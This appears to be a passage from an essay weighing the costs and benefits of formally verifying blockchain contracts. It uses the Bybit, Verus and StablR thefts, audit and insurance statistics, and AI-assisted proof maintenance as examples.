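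If verification made contract bugs rare, some thieves would target keys and employees instead, as TRM thinks attackers already did in 2025.

### Bybit, Verus and StablR

Bybit kept a large amount of ether in a contract that released money only when several employees signed. In February 2025, attackers broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, which made the wallet software, and altered the web page that Bybit's employees used. The page showed a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed replaced the wallet contract's code, and the attackers then emptied the wallet. Fortune's *north korea stole a record amount of crypto* (2025) reports that the FBI blamed North Korea.

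The contract did what its designers intended when it accepted the employees' signatures. Proving that nobody could move money without enough signatures wouldn't have prevented the theft, because the employees had provided enough. Proving Ethereum's own software correct wouldn't have helped either.

A different design might have prevented the Bybit theft. If the contract had delayed every change to its code by 48 hours, and somebody had proved that no sequence of transactions could avoid the delay, Bybit would have had two days to notice the change and cancel it. The employees' computers could also have compared a hash of the web page with the hash of an approved version. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* describes a similar practice of tying each proof to one exact binary, so that users can check they are running the verified program.

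The Verus theft of May 2026 is much better evidence for Buterin. Verus runs a bridge, which takes in assets on one blockchain and releases matching assets on another. A thief took about $11.6 million because the bridge didn't check that the amount it paid out matched the amount deposited. Such a bridge might correctly confirm that someone had made a deposit, then pay out 1,000 coins for a deposit of one.

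The natural theorem to prove is that the bridge never releases more than people have put in. An attempt to prove it would fail at the payment step, because nothing in the program would connect the amount released to the amount deposited. If the developers had proved only that the bridge recognises genuine deposits, the proof could have succeeded despite the flaw. Thieves stole from Verus again on 23 July, and Blockaid linked both thefts to the same bridge contract and the same class of bug. A proof that covered every payment would have ruled out that class of bug.

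StablR issues stablecoins, tokens meant to hold the value of an ordinary currency. In May 2026 an attacker compromised a key that could mint its tokens. It would be sensible to prove that only the holder of the minting key can create tokens, but this would have remained true during the attack because the attacker had the key. Customers care that every token has real money behind it, which the contract can't check because it has no access to StablR's bank account.

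Verification could still limit the damage after a theft like this. A contract could allow the key to create at most 1% of the existing supply each day, and require a second key to change the limit. Developers could then prove that a thief with one key can't exceed the limit. A contract could limit withdrawals in the same way. Drift, a trading service, lost $285 million within 12 minutes in April, so even an hourly limit could have saved most of the money, provided the thieves couldn't remove the limit.

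These limits also hinder honest users, who may have a good reason to move a lot of money quickly. A proof can guarantee that a limit works, but the owners first have to accept the limit.

### When a proof costs less than the risk

Nethermind sells verification and acknowledges that it has a stake in the question, but it still concludes that for most software, a proof costs more than it saves. Whether a proof is worth buying depends on its price, the money at risk, the chance of a theft, and how much the proof would reduce that chance.

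Suppose a contract holds $100 million and has a 2% chance each year of losing it all to a bug. A proof that halves this chance saves $1 million a year on average, so a price of $600,000 is reasonable. For a contract that holds $5 million, the same proof saves only $50,000 a year and takes 12 years to pay for itself. If AI cuts the price to $60,000, the payback time falls to a little over a year. If AI also doubles the chance that a thief finds a bug, the payback time falls to about seven months. These figures are invented, but AI does affect both the price of a proof and the chance of theft.

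The price probably won't fall equally for every part of the work. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that startups now aim to verify software in hours or days. As recently as July 2025, according to Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, it took four person-weeks to prove that any transaction one blockchain accepts can pay its fees. The company's AI agents were much less effective then.

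But people still have to agree on what to prove. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human labor went into the theorem statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of review. A full cryptographic protocol can require people to check a thousand lines of Lean. If that review costs $40,000, verifying the protocol will cost at least that much, however cheap the proof becomes.

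Some of the benefit also comes from people writing the specification. Nethermind describes how this exposed two mistakes in a contract for pooled investments before anyone attempted a proof. One was a rounding error, and the other was a flaw in the re-entrancy protection that could lock out a legitimate user.

Nethermind thinks verification is most worthwhile for shared infrastructure, such as zkVMs and the programs that check their proofs, because so much other software depends on it. If 200 contracts rely on one verifier, proving that verifier correct once benefits all of them. Verifiers are also fairly small and easier to specify precisely than most applications. This is a good argument, and it favors much the same software as Buterin's test of whether the goal is simpler than the code.

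Nethermind's estimate for the whole industry is weaker. It assumes that code failures caused 15% to 20% of the roughly $3.5 billion lost in 2025, or about $500 million to $700 million. It believes the industry spends less than $100 million a year on verification, and concludes that the work is worth the money. But comparing these totals doesn't show a buyer how much theft the next $10 million of verification would prevent. Balancer, a trading service, lost about $128 million in November 2025 even though parts of it had been formally verified. The estimate also includes many thefts from applications, so it doesn't directly measure the savings from verifying zkVMs.

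Nethermind adds that a system that gives wrong answers damages trust more than an employee who falls for a trick. This seems plausible, especially for a blockchain whose main attraction is that nobody has to trust its operators, but the lost trust is hard to measure in dollars.

Audits have a similar coverage problem. CoinGecko found that 147 of 245 attacks hit independently audited platforms. Only about 11% of those incidents involved a contract flaw within the audit's scope, though these still cost $396 million. If developers verify the same code that auditors already examine, most attacks like the other 89% will still be possible.

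Insurance covers little of the risk. CoinGecko found that active coverage from leading crypto insurers had fallen from $163 million to $130 million, less than 4% of the losses it counted over 19 months.

### Keeping proofs up to date

Proofs also need maintenance. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code for copying memory that Ochem had proved correct seven years earlier. The code had not changed, but the latest version of the proving tool could no longer complete the proof because its search methods had changed. Repairing the proof would have taken several days, which was hard to justify for code Ochem already knew was correct, so he gave the job to an AI agent. Ochem works for AdaCore, which sells verification tools.

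This favors contracts that nobody can change. Once developers have proved such a contract correct and deployed it, they can keep the old checker with the proof and never update either. But the specification has to be right the first time.

Ethereum's software keeps changing, so it needs new proofs and repairs to old ones. Agents can already do some of this. In Anthropic's project, Claude fixed bugs it found in the libraries and then proved the corrected versions safe.
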